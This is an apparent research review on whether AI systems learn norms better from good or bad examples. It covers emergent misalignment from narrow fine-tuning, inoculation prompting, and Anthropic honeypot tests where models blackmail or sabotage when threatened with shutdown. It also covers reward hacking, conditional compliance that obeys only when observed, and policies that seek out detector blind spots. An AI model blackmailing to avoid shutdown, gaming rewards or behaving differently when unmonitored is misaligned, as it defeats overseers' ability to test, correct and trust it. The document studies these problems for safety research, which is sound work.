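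Most methods that teach norms from violations train against the violating reply, either by penalizing it or by using it as the rejected half of a pair. This lowers the reply's probability, but the lost probability can go to another bad reply. The most alarming experiments involve training models to imitate violations. They still matter here because a wrong label can make a method train towards a violation instead of against it.

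### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

How often it happens depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

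Betley's team also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither set produced broad misconduct in the original tests, so the effect of the same insecure code depended on what the request implied about why the assistant wrote it. In the email example, a model that imitates the £40,000 reply learns an exception if the client's consent is on file, but may otherwise learn that it is the kind of assistant that betrays clients.

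In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers from any field made it broadly misaligned. For example, when they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect.

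They also found the effect without giving the model any bad text to imitate. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. Of their results, this is the most similar to the danger of a faulty labeller, but it doesn't show how many wrong labels a developer can tolerate, because the grader rewarded bad answers systematically.

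Wang and colleagues trace the effect to features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable kinds of text. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and matched them to web texts about villains and domination. On this account, the training examples strengthen a character that the model already learned from its pretraining text.

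Training on insecure code does not reliably cause broader misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code for comparison. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed broad misconduct in both insecure-code runs, and three others showed it in one. The misconduct also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But to choose the stopping point, a developer has to know what misconduct to test for. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two models affected in both runs, also behaved much like the fully trained version.

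### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of remedy with questions that resembled the training data. They asked the first two models below to answer in a Python template, and presented the questions to the third as material for a class.

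| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The first row is the most worrying, because developers usually mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Some misalignment remained under the template even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix. Training on good chats afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly. The third row weakens the conclusion from Betley's control, but GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue.

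The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be specific. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Testing only ordinary conversations would miss this, so tests of a norm should include prompts that resemble the violations in the training data.

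### Changing what a bad example implies

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and removes it before the model is used. The bad reply stays the same, but it now appears to follow the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English after the instruction was removed.

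Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of imitation shows why. For a choice between whole replies, the direct push on the imitated reply's score is proportional to

$$1 - \pi(y \mid x)$$

The push is 0.99 when the leak has a probability of 0.01, but only 0.10 when an instruction to leak has already raised that probability to 0.90.

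Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced broad misconduct in all three cases. Prompts that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect, which supports their explanation. Even without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, such as writing insecure code, so the remedy did not teach a norm against insecure code.

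A more specific instruction can also reduce the narrow behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on code that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts included instructions to write such code, the model later cheated less and produced more correct solutions than when it was trained without those instructions. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But the method is sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour at all, possibly because the models refused the harmful request.

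The suppressed behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculated models rarely claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did when the researchers restored the instruction. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that bring back more of the behaviour produce internal activity more similar to what the original instruction produces.

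In another test, models learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and harmless variants of the instruction produced no misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable fix.

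A related approach changes the model's beliefs about the bad act before training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The paper reports that documents separating reward hacking from bad behaviour in general eliminated the emergent misalignment.

### Reading about AI that misbehaves

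A model can also pick up expectations from documents about other AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, including news articles, research papers and fiction. The AI chose the harmful option in one set of documents and the acceptable option in the other, and each set made up about 1% of one model's training text. They trained another model on ordinary text from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

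They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. The generated documents covered the topics of only some of the questions.

| Training text | Harmful choices, topics in the documents | Harmful choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

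The good documents had a large effect and the bad ones a small effect, and only the effect of the good documents carried over to other topics. Even the 51% score isn't a strong preference for harm, since random choice would score 50%. The ordinary text also contained many stories about dangerous AI, so the added bad documents may have contributed less that was new.

After later safety training, the model trained on good documents still made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made them 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad documents also ended up making fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train against behaviour that a model already represents clearly. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of the initial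 training, the harm persisted after safety training.

These results favour documents about good conduct, but they do not favour leaving out misconduct, because many of those documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. In a separate test, the documents about good conduct did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Are prohibitions harder to maintain?

Alex Turner argues in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* that a value that only stops an action gets too little reinforcement to develop. Turner thinks of an agent's values as learned influences that activate in particular situations. A baby, for example, first learns to drink the juice in front of it, then to turn towards juice nearby, then to cross a room for it. Each success strengthens the steps that led to it, until the baby can make plans to get juice.

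A prohibition on killing activates only when the agent is about to kill, and then it stops the action. It doesn't lead the agent into more situations where it would activate and grow stronger. Meanwhile, the agent's other values keep developing, and they may produce plans that cause deaths without making the killing obvious enough to activate the prohibition. Turner therefore recommends teaching an agent to protect people. For the email agent, this would mean teaching it to protect clients' confidential information instead of only penalizing leaks.

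Turner presents this as intuition, without experiments, and the replies challenge several steps. One commenter says that what matters is how much the agent's choices change the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$, the variance is

$$q(1-q)$$

If a courier trespasses on half its trips, the variance in whether it trespasses is 0.25. If it trespasses on one trip in a hundred, the variance is about 0.01, and if it never trespasses, it learns nothing more from the penalty. But an agent also learns nothing more from a positive value that is always satisfied, such as wanting juice while carrying a juice dispenser, or never satisfied, such as wanting juice in a desert.

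Another commenter compares juice with mouldy food. Avoiding mould can take several steps, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them, so a prohibition can also lead to planning. The commenter suggests that positive values encourage more planning because they usually pick out a small set of desirable situations. If it were very easy to kill people by accident, avoiding it would take skill, and the prohibition might become more sophisticated. Someone replying accepts this but still sees a difference, because the world would provide the opportunities for practice, rather than the prohibition's own influence on the agent.

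Another objection is that the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, since rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions favour the same choice as rewards of 0 and −1. One reply is that this holds for an optimal policy, but that during learning a positive reward strengthens a habit and a penalty weakens it, so the agent may end up with different habits. The scale can also affect which choices an agent seeks out. If at least one option earns a positive reward, the agent can gain by reaching the choice, and if both options are penalised, it can avoid a loss by staying away. Positive rewards are therefore not always safer. The merchant in Neufeld and colleagues' example could linger in a dangerous area to collect rewards for compliance.

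Synthetic examples partly answer Turner's concern about lack of practice. During training, a generator can keep placing the courier at the garden gate even after the courier has stopped going there on its own. This would maintain the prohibition but not make it part of the agent's plans, and that part of the argument remains untested.

### Anthropic's experiments with good examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of training on Anthropic's Claude models, using honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt an AI to misbehave. In one, an AI that is about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

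The researchers generated similar situations and trained the model on responses in which it resisted the temptation. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", the dilemma was the user's: they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave them careful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
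|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though the training situations closely resembled the test. The quality of the reasoning mattered much more. For the difficult advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

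The advice dataset also produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which training on the honeypots did not improve. This result is better evidence of a general norm than the honeypot scores are, because the advice looks very different from the tests. But the two datasets differ in situation, writing process and amount of text, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

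Another experiment used documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. With a large set that emphasized the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting model and test differed from those in the advice experiment, so these figures don't show that documents work less well than advice. In separate experiments, models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others throughout.

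Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never used blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did in up to 96% of cases. The change in released models is weaker evidence than the experiments, because Anthropic altered many parts of the training and had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test.

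None of this compares good examples with violations. Even the training on tempting situations used only responses that resisted the temptation. The instructions for generating constitution documents forbid examples of Claude misbehaving, in case the model learns that Claude behaves this way. That caution is reasonable given emergent misalignment, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether including such examples does harm.

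### Which comparisons isolate the effect?

To find out whether positive or negative examples work better, an experiment has to change only the kind of example.

| Comparison | What differs | Does it isolate positive from negative examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect advice, at OpenAI | The answers that the model imitates | Yes, but only for imitation |
| Insecure code with or without a legitimate purpose | The request | No, both sets contain the same bad code |
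| Documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AI | The AI's choice and the reasons for it | Nearly, for reading, but many good documents also describe the rejected harm |
| Resisting temptation or giving difficult advice, at Anthropic | Situation, reasoning and amount of text | No, every example shows good conduct |

None of these experiments compares imitating good conduct with training against violations, which is the choice a developer faces when teaching a norm. A direct test would take three copies of one model and give them equal amounts of training on the same situations that tempt it to violate the norm. The first copy would imitate good responses, the second would be penalized for bad ones, and the third would get both kinds of training.

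Setlur and colleagues' experiments with correct and incorrect mathematical solutions are the nearest equivalent to a test comparing positive and negative examples of norms. Such a test would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since a model could avoid every violation by refusing to help.

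## Does the agent treat the norm as a rule or as a cost?

An agent that never breaks a norm during training may have learned that the violation is forbidden, or only that it reduces reward. The difference shows when breaking the norm would gain the agent more reward than the penalty takes away. Baum and colleagues argue that rewards and penalties can only teach an agent that a violation reduces its reward, and only where something detects the violation.

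### Why a reward can only set a price

They argue that training by reward changes a policy only through the scores it gives to behaviour. This is still true when a written rule is added to a model's instructions, because scored behaviour also shaped how the model responds to written rules. A model that treats the rule as binding and one that follows it only when doing so increases its reward will act alike wherever breaking the rule would lower their reward.

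A reward also adds every consideration into one number, so the email agent weighs its confidentiality norm against the value of the deal. Baum and colleagues call this "flattening". The term comes from *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), where it means combining task decisions and norms into a single policy. Jahn and colleagues add that norms apply to types of action, such as respecting privacy, while a policy chooses particular outputs, such as a string of text.

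A penalty is the right way to represent some norms. Most people accept that a driver in a hurry may occasionally speed and pay the fine. Baum and colleagues are concerned with norms that protect particular people from being used for someone else's ends, such as those against fraud or breaches of confidence. These can yield to other norms, but not to the violator's own goals. A penalty expresses the norm well if the courier's customer would happily take a small fee for each crossing, but not if the customer means "never for your convenience".

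### Two ways for the penalty to fail

Let $g$ be what the agent gains by a violation, $p$ the penalty and $q$ the share of violations that training notices. An agent that weighs gains against costs breaks the norm whenever

$$g > q\,p$$

Suppose the courier's penalty for crossing the garden is 5, and crossing saves two steps. On an ordinary delivery, each step reduces the reward by 1, so $g = 2$ and the penalty is enough to deter crossing. On an urgent delivery, each step reduces the reward by 5, so crossing gains 10 and the courier crosses even though it is certain to be penalized. The penalty also fails on ordinary deliveries if training penalizes only 30% of crossings, because the expected penalty is then $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, which is less than 2.

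| Delivery | Crossings noticed | Garden, after expected penalty | Yard | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 14 − 5 = 9 | 12 | Yard |
| Urgent | 100% | 30 − 5 = 25 | 20 | Garden |
| Ordinary | 30% | 14 − 1.5 = 12.5 | 12 | Garden |

Baum and colleagues call the failure in the urgent case outbidding. A designer who foresees both problems can raise the penalty, but if 30% of violations are noticed, the penalty has to exceed $10/0.3$, or about 33, to deter violations on urgent deliveries. The designer also has to know how urgent a delivery can get.

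As evidence that reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm, Baum and colleagues cite a language model that Anthropic researchers trained in environments where the scoring could be exploited. When the model could see that a grader rewarded answering harmful requests, it answered 29% of them, compared with 0.7% before this training. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse. The researchers were trying to make a model that seeks reward, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

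### The courier that can see the camera

So far the courier hasn't known which crossings would be detected during training. Suppose a camera at the garden gate is on for 30% of trips, and the courier can see its light. The courier can take the yard when the camera is on and the garden when it is off, for an average return of $0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 14 = 13.4$, compared with 12 for a courier that always complies. Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference, because a courier that watches the light never incurs it.

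Baum and colleagues call this conditional compliance. They distinguish episodes that are scored during training from episodes in which a violation would be detected, which gives three kinds of trip.

| Trip | Always complies | Complies only when the camera is on | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | Yard, 12 | Yard, 12 | None |
| Camera off, but the delivery still earns reward | Yard, 12 | Garden, 14 | Favours the conditional policy by 2 |
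| No record of the trip at all | Yard | Garden | None |

To see why the penalty can't separate the policies, let $\nu(e)$ be 1 if training would notice a violation in episode $e$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(e)$ be 1 if the policy breaks the norm in that episode. The total penalty is

$$\sum_e p\,\nu(e)\,v(e)$$

The policy that always complies has $v(e) = 0$ for every $e$, and a conditional policy that judges the camera correctly has $v(e) = 0$ whenever $\nu(e) = 1$. Both sums are therefore zero, whatever the penalty.

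More measurement doesn't remove the problem, because recording an unnoticed trip makes it a noticed one. Baum and colleagues compare this to missing data. If the records contain only crossings that the camera caught, they can't be used to estimate how often the courier crosses when the camera is off.

A developer can test the courier with a hidden second camera. Failing is informative, but a courier that passes may have recognised the test. The strength of the evidence from a pass therefore depends on how well the courier can spot tests, and Baum and colleagues point out that no test can establish this. Suppose a courier that obeys the norm only when it thinks it is observed has a 10% chance of mistaking each hidden test for an unobserved trip, independently of the others. It would have about a 0.003% chance of passing 100 tests, so a perfect record is strong evidence against such a policy,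 but no evidence against one that always recognises the test.

### Why task pressure matters

If both policies fit the training records equally well, something other than the records must determine which one the agent learns. *Norms at a Price*, an earlier version of the argument by Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), took no position on which it would be. A preference for simple policies would favour unconditional compliance, which doesn't require checking for a camera. But a language model can often already tell tests from real use, so a tendency to reuse existing abilities would favour the conditional policy.

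The later paper adds goal pressure, Baum and colleagues' term for how strongly training rewards finishing the task compared with stopping or asking for help. On trips with the camera off, the conditional policy now earns more than the compliant one instead of tying with it. The advantage grows when the permitted routes fail. If the yard and the road are both closed, the conditional courier earns 14, while the compliant one stays in the depot and earns 0.

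The designer could reward the courier for reporting that no permitted route is open. A reward of 8 would cut the advantage of crossing from 14 to 6. But if the reward exceeds 12 and nobody checks the reports, the courier gains more from a false report than from using an open yard. Baum and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for handing decisions back, but expect this only to make violations rarer.

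How much goal pressure matters depends on how often an agent can complete a task only by violating the norm unnoticed. Baum and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They cite experiments in which some language models behaved worse when they thought nobody was watching, or tried to evade monitoring, though results varied widely between models.

### When is a price high enough?

A reward cannot always outweigh a penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy safe, provided that rewards are bounded and that failure follows within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable. For example, if entering the garden can never add more than 10 to the courier's reward for a delivery, a penalty of 11 for every entry will keep it out.

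The required penalty depends on the reward, so the guarantee fails if rewards exceed those the designer allowed for. The penalty also depends on the agent's discount factor $\gamma$, because the formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 20 steps, this factor is about 8.

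Their result doesn't extend to norms that tolerate some violations. Suppose the customer allows the courier to cross on one trip in ten. The courier will cross on every ordinary trip if the penalty is below 2, and never if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the garden and the yard are worth the same, so the courier has no reason to prefer crossing on one trip in ten to crossing on all of them.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a similar guarantee by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Their algorithm finds the smallest weight on an ethical reward that makes every optimal policy in a given environment ethically optimal. They choose the smallest weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. The courier's penalty for violating the norm would then be just above 2, so a small increase in the penalty per step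 would make the violation worthwhile.

These theorems narrow the first part of Baum and colleagues' argument. A penalty can work as well as a rule when the environment is known, the stakes are limited, and every violation is detected. None of these conditions holds for agents that handle email or run errands in a city, and no penalty deters a violation that the agent correctly expects to go unnoticed.

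### Does the objective settle what the agent learns?

Baum and colleagues limit their claim to "what the objective encodes and selects for, not what the trained network contains". They accept that something like a real constraint might develop inside a network, but argue that the reward doesn't select for it and that behaviour can't prove it is there.

Even if the reward includes a penalty for violating the norm, the agent won't necessarily violate it when the gain is larger. The argument assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties, but many trained policies don't do this anew at each decision. Suppose a courier learned a table of Q-values when each step carried a penalty of 1. If the step penalty then rises to 5, the table doesn't change by itself, and the courier keeps taking the yard. It crosses the garden only if it trains again under the new step penalty, or if it has already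 learned to take urgency into account and trade it against the norm.

A capable language model is more likely than a tabular agent to make such a trade, since it can read that a delivery is urgent and reason about what to do. But training could also have given it a habit of avoiding gardens regardless of urgency. The reward alone doesn't determine which of these it learns, so experiments have to test the prediction that an agent will make the trade for each kind of agent. The courier calculations show what the best policy under the reward would do, but a trained agent may fall short of that policy in ways that happen to protect the norm.

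The claim about evidence is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions. If two policies differ only on unrecorded trips, no one can use the records to tell them apart. Baum and colleagues go further and say that developers should presume better compliance is conditional until they can rule out that the model recognised the test. Putting the burden of proof on developers is a choice that makes sense for a norm against leaking private messages but would be excessive for a norm against long replies.

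### What synthetic examples change

The developer knows which synthetic examples are violations from how they were made, and so can identify every violation in the generated set during training. A generator can also vary how much reward the agent gets for breaking the norm, for example by producing both urgent and ordinary deliveries, and the developer can check whether the penalty deters violations in both. This addresses outbidding, where the reward for a violation exceeds the penalty, but only in the cases the generator covers.

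Most of the methods described so far train a classifier on generated violations and then use it to score the agent's behaviour. The classifier can miss some of the agent's violations even if every label in its training set was correct. If it recognises lawn crossings but misses 70% of crossings through the greenhouse, for example, then $q$ is 0.3 for the greenhouse.

A generator can also target conditional compliance by placing the courier at the gate with the camera off and still labelling the crossing a violation. After enough such cases, the camera's light no longer predicts the penalty. The courier may still find another sign of a generated case, such as a garden that is always empty. Baum and colleagues make this point about hidden tests in general: each one extends the range of situations in which training detects violations, but violations outside that range still go undetected.

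Part of the argument doesn't apply to training by imitation. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that supervised fine-tuning, whether on demonstrations or on documents that explain a norm, attaches no penalty to violations. A courier trained to copy yard trips has never received a penalty to weigh against the two steps saved. The same is true of a language model trained on Anthropic's "difficult advice" examples, which explain why a norm matters. Imitation data still don't show what the agent does when nobody is watching, so the problem of evidence remains.

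Direct preference optimization falls somewhere between treating the norm as a rule and treating it as a cost. It doesn't add a penalty to a task reward, but if a developer prefers compliant replies in some pairs and successful ones in others, the model still learns a single ranking that combines compliance and success.

### Giving the norm absolute priority

A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty for violating the norm, so the designer can instead keep the norm and the task on separate scales. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. Each act has a deontic weight, which measures how far it upholds or violates the agent's duties, and a value, which measures how good its results are. The agent compares expected deontic weight first and uses expected value only to break ties.

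This is called a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. On an urgent delivery, the garden scores (−1, 30) and the yard scores (0, 20), so the courier takes the yard, and would do so however large the garden's second number was. Neufeld's norm-guided agent and Alcaraz's Lex rank actions the same way.

In general, no single reward can give a norm absolute priority over other goals. Suppose an act gains $g$ but has a probability $\varepsilon$ of violating the norm. Absolute priority rules out the act for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, so a penalty $p$ would have to satisfy $\varepsilon p > g$ for all of them, which no finite $p$ can do. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that, if one outcome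 is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Without it, an agent can still maximize expected utility, but its utilities may be lists of numbers, compared by their first entries and then by later ones to break ties.

#### Allowing for risk

Under strict priority, even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the garden from the yard route means the courier must take the road, or stay in the depot if the road carries a risk too. Barrington avoids this by rounding expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of some number $n$, which depends on the context. With $n = 0.1$, a 1% chance of slipping has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to 0. The yard then ties with the road on deontic weight, and the courier takes the yard because it has the higher value. Deliberately crossing the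 garden still has a weight of −1.

Other philosophers have proposed ignoring small probabilities instead. Barrington objects that this treats a tiny risk of killing one person like the same risk of killing a billion. With a risk of one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 in the first case, which rounds to zero, but 10,000 in the second.

Rounding also helps when every option carries a serious risk of violating a duty. Suppose one option is very slightly riskier than another but would cure billions of headaches. Their weights will almost always round to the same number, so the agent can choose the cure. An agent that ignores small probabilities but doesn't round would have to take the slightly safer option, however many headaches the other would cure.

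But small risks can add up. A courier that makes 100 trips with a 1% risk each will make one crossing on average, although every trip is permissible on its own. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. A reinforcement-learning agent would then need a running total of past risks in its state.

#### Ronnie's revolver

Rounding makes the agent violate a standard principle of rational choice. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He points a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

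| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie would have to refrain if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, because no number of lives saved could justify killing Amber, and he should also refrain if he knew that it wasn't, since frightening her achieves nothing. But he doesn't know, and if we round a 1% risk of killing to zero, his choice depends on expected value. He then ought to pull the trigger if enough people would otherwise die.

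Barrington's agent violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not some fact is true, you ought to do it without knowing the fact. Any agent that maximizes expected value satisfies this principle, so Barrington's agent can't be maximizing expected value. Barrington accepts the violation on the grounds that uncertainty removes the duty but leaves the reason to save lives. Shakerinava and colleagues' agent, which has strict priority without rounding, satisfies the corresponding axiom but can't take even the smallest extra risk for any gain.

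#### Can training produce such an agent?

Barrington promises in the abstract to "prove some results" about training as well as behaviour. The revolver case shows that these agents don't maximize expected value, but Barrington discusses training informally, sketching two designs and offering no theorem or experiment.

One design rewards the agent according to the risks it takes as well as the results. Suppose a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Training would punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. In the other design, a maximizer proposes acts and a separately trained vetoer blocks those with unacceptable risks, so the maximizer doesn't make the final decision.

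Barrington uses these designs to answer the objection that advanced agents will learn to drop their duties because doing so earns more reward. Under the risk-based reward, the agent gains nothing by violating a duty. But this assumes that the punishment outweighs every possible task reward. If the reward is a single number and the stakes have no upper limit, a large enough task reward can outweigh the punishment, and the agent then gains by violating the duty.

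Keeping two separate rewards avoids this. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove that their algorithms can learn a strict priority order if, among other conditions, the states and actions are finite and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Because the agent's estimates are never exact, it treats actions as tied if their scores on the higher-priority reward differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. The guarantee requires $\tau$ to be smaller than any real difference between actions, and the designer usually can't know those differences in advance. For larger tolerances, the loss on the higher-priority reward can reach $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 1, the same loss as one immediate garden crossing.

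*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the equation behind Q-learning's guarantees fails in its version of the problem, where each objective except the last can have a threshold that counts as good enough. So whether an agent can learn a priority order depends on how the designer sets it up. Skalse and colleagues guarantee compliance only for the final policy, so the agent may break the norm while it learns.

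Baum and colleagues agree that strict priority prevents a large enough reward from overriding a norm, but object that it applies the same ranking in every context. If the ban on crossing the garden always comes first, the courier can't cross it to pull a drowning child from the customer's pond. Ranking rescue above trespass would solve that case, but the designer would have to foresee the others.

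They also point out that priority doesn't change which violations training detects. Suppose the courier learns its deontic weights from recorded crossings. If training detects 30% of them at random, the garden's learned weight is −0.3 instead of −1. Strict priority still rules out crossing the garden, which the penalty of 5 failed to do. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the norm still holds at 30% detection but not at 4%, because −0.04 rounds to zero. If the courier can see that the camera is off, the garden's learned weight on those trips is 0, the same as the yard's, so the courier chooses by value and crosses the garden.

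## What can be proved or tested about compliance?

A courier that complies only when the camera is on can pass every recorded test, so a clean record can't prove that it treats the norm as binding. Developers can establish narrower facts, but each depends on assumptions. For example, Chou and colleagues' proofs about recovering constraints assume that the learner has an accurate model of how the agent moves.

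| What a developer can establish | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A violation detector's miss rate is probably below some figure | The test cases are an independent random sample of the violations it will face |
| Violations stay within a limit on average | The cost function registers every violation, and the final policy meets the limit |
| The policy breaks each norm as rarely as possible | The labels and the model of the environment are correct, and the agent has learned an optimal policy |
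| The agent never breaks the rule, even during training | A separate component blocks actions, using a correct rule and a correct model of what can happen |

### Testing a violation detector

Suppose a developer tests the courier's trespass detector on 3,000 newly generated garden crossings and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{3000}$. The chance falls to 5% when

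$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. For $n$ tests without a miss, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the generator made the 3,000 crossings by slightly altering 30 originals, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 independent cases, which would put the bound near 10%. The developer also needs new test cases after retraining the detector on the ones it missed.

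Even a valid bound covers only the kinds of crossing that the generator produces. Suppose 2% of real crossings go through the greenhouse, which the generator never uses, and the detector misses all of them. The bound on the overall miss rate is then

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 100\% \approx 2.1\%$$

Testing another million lawn crossings would shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged.

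A policy that searches for misses makes even 2.1% too optimistic. Suppose that during training the courier tries 1,000 different crossings, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Once the courier finds such a crossing, it can repeat it on every trip. If it does, the detector misses all of the courier's crossings, even though it still misses only 0.1% of randomly generated ones. A developer can train a policy to get past the detector and use that policy's crossings as a harder test, but the result depends on how well the policy searched.

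### Small risks over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that isn't looking for gaps. If an email agent has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in each of 1,000 independent replies, it has about a 63% chance of leaking at least once. To keep that risk to 1%, the chance per reply must be about 0.001%. Confirming that by testing would take about 300,000 independent replies without a leak.

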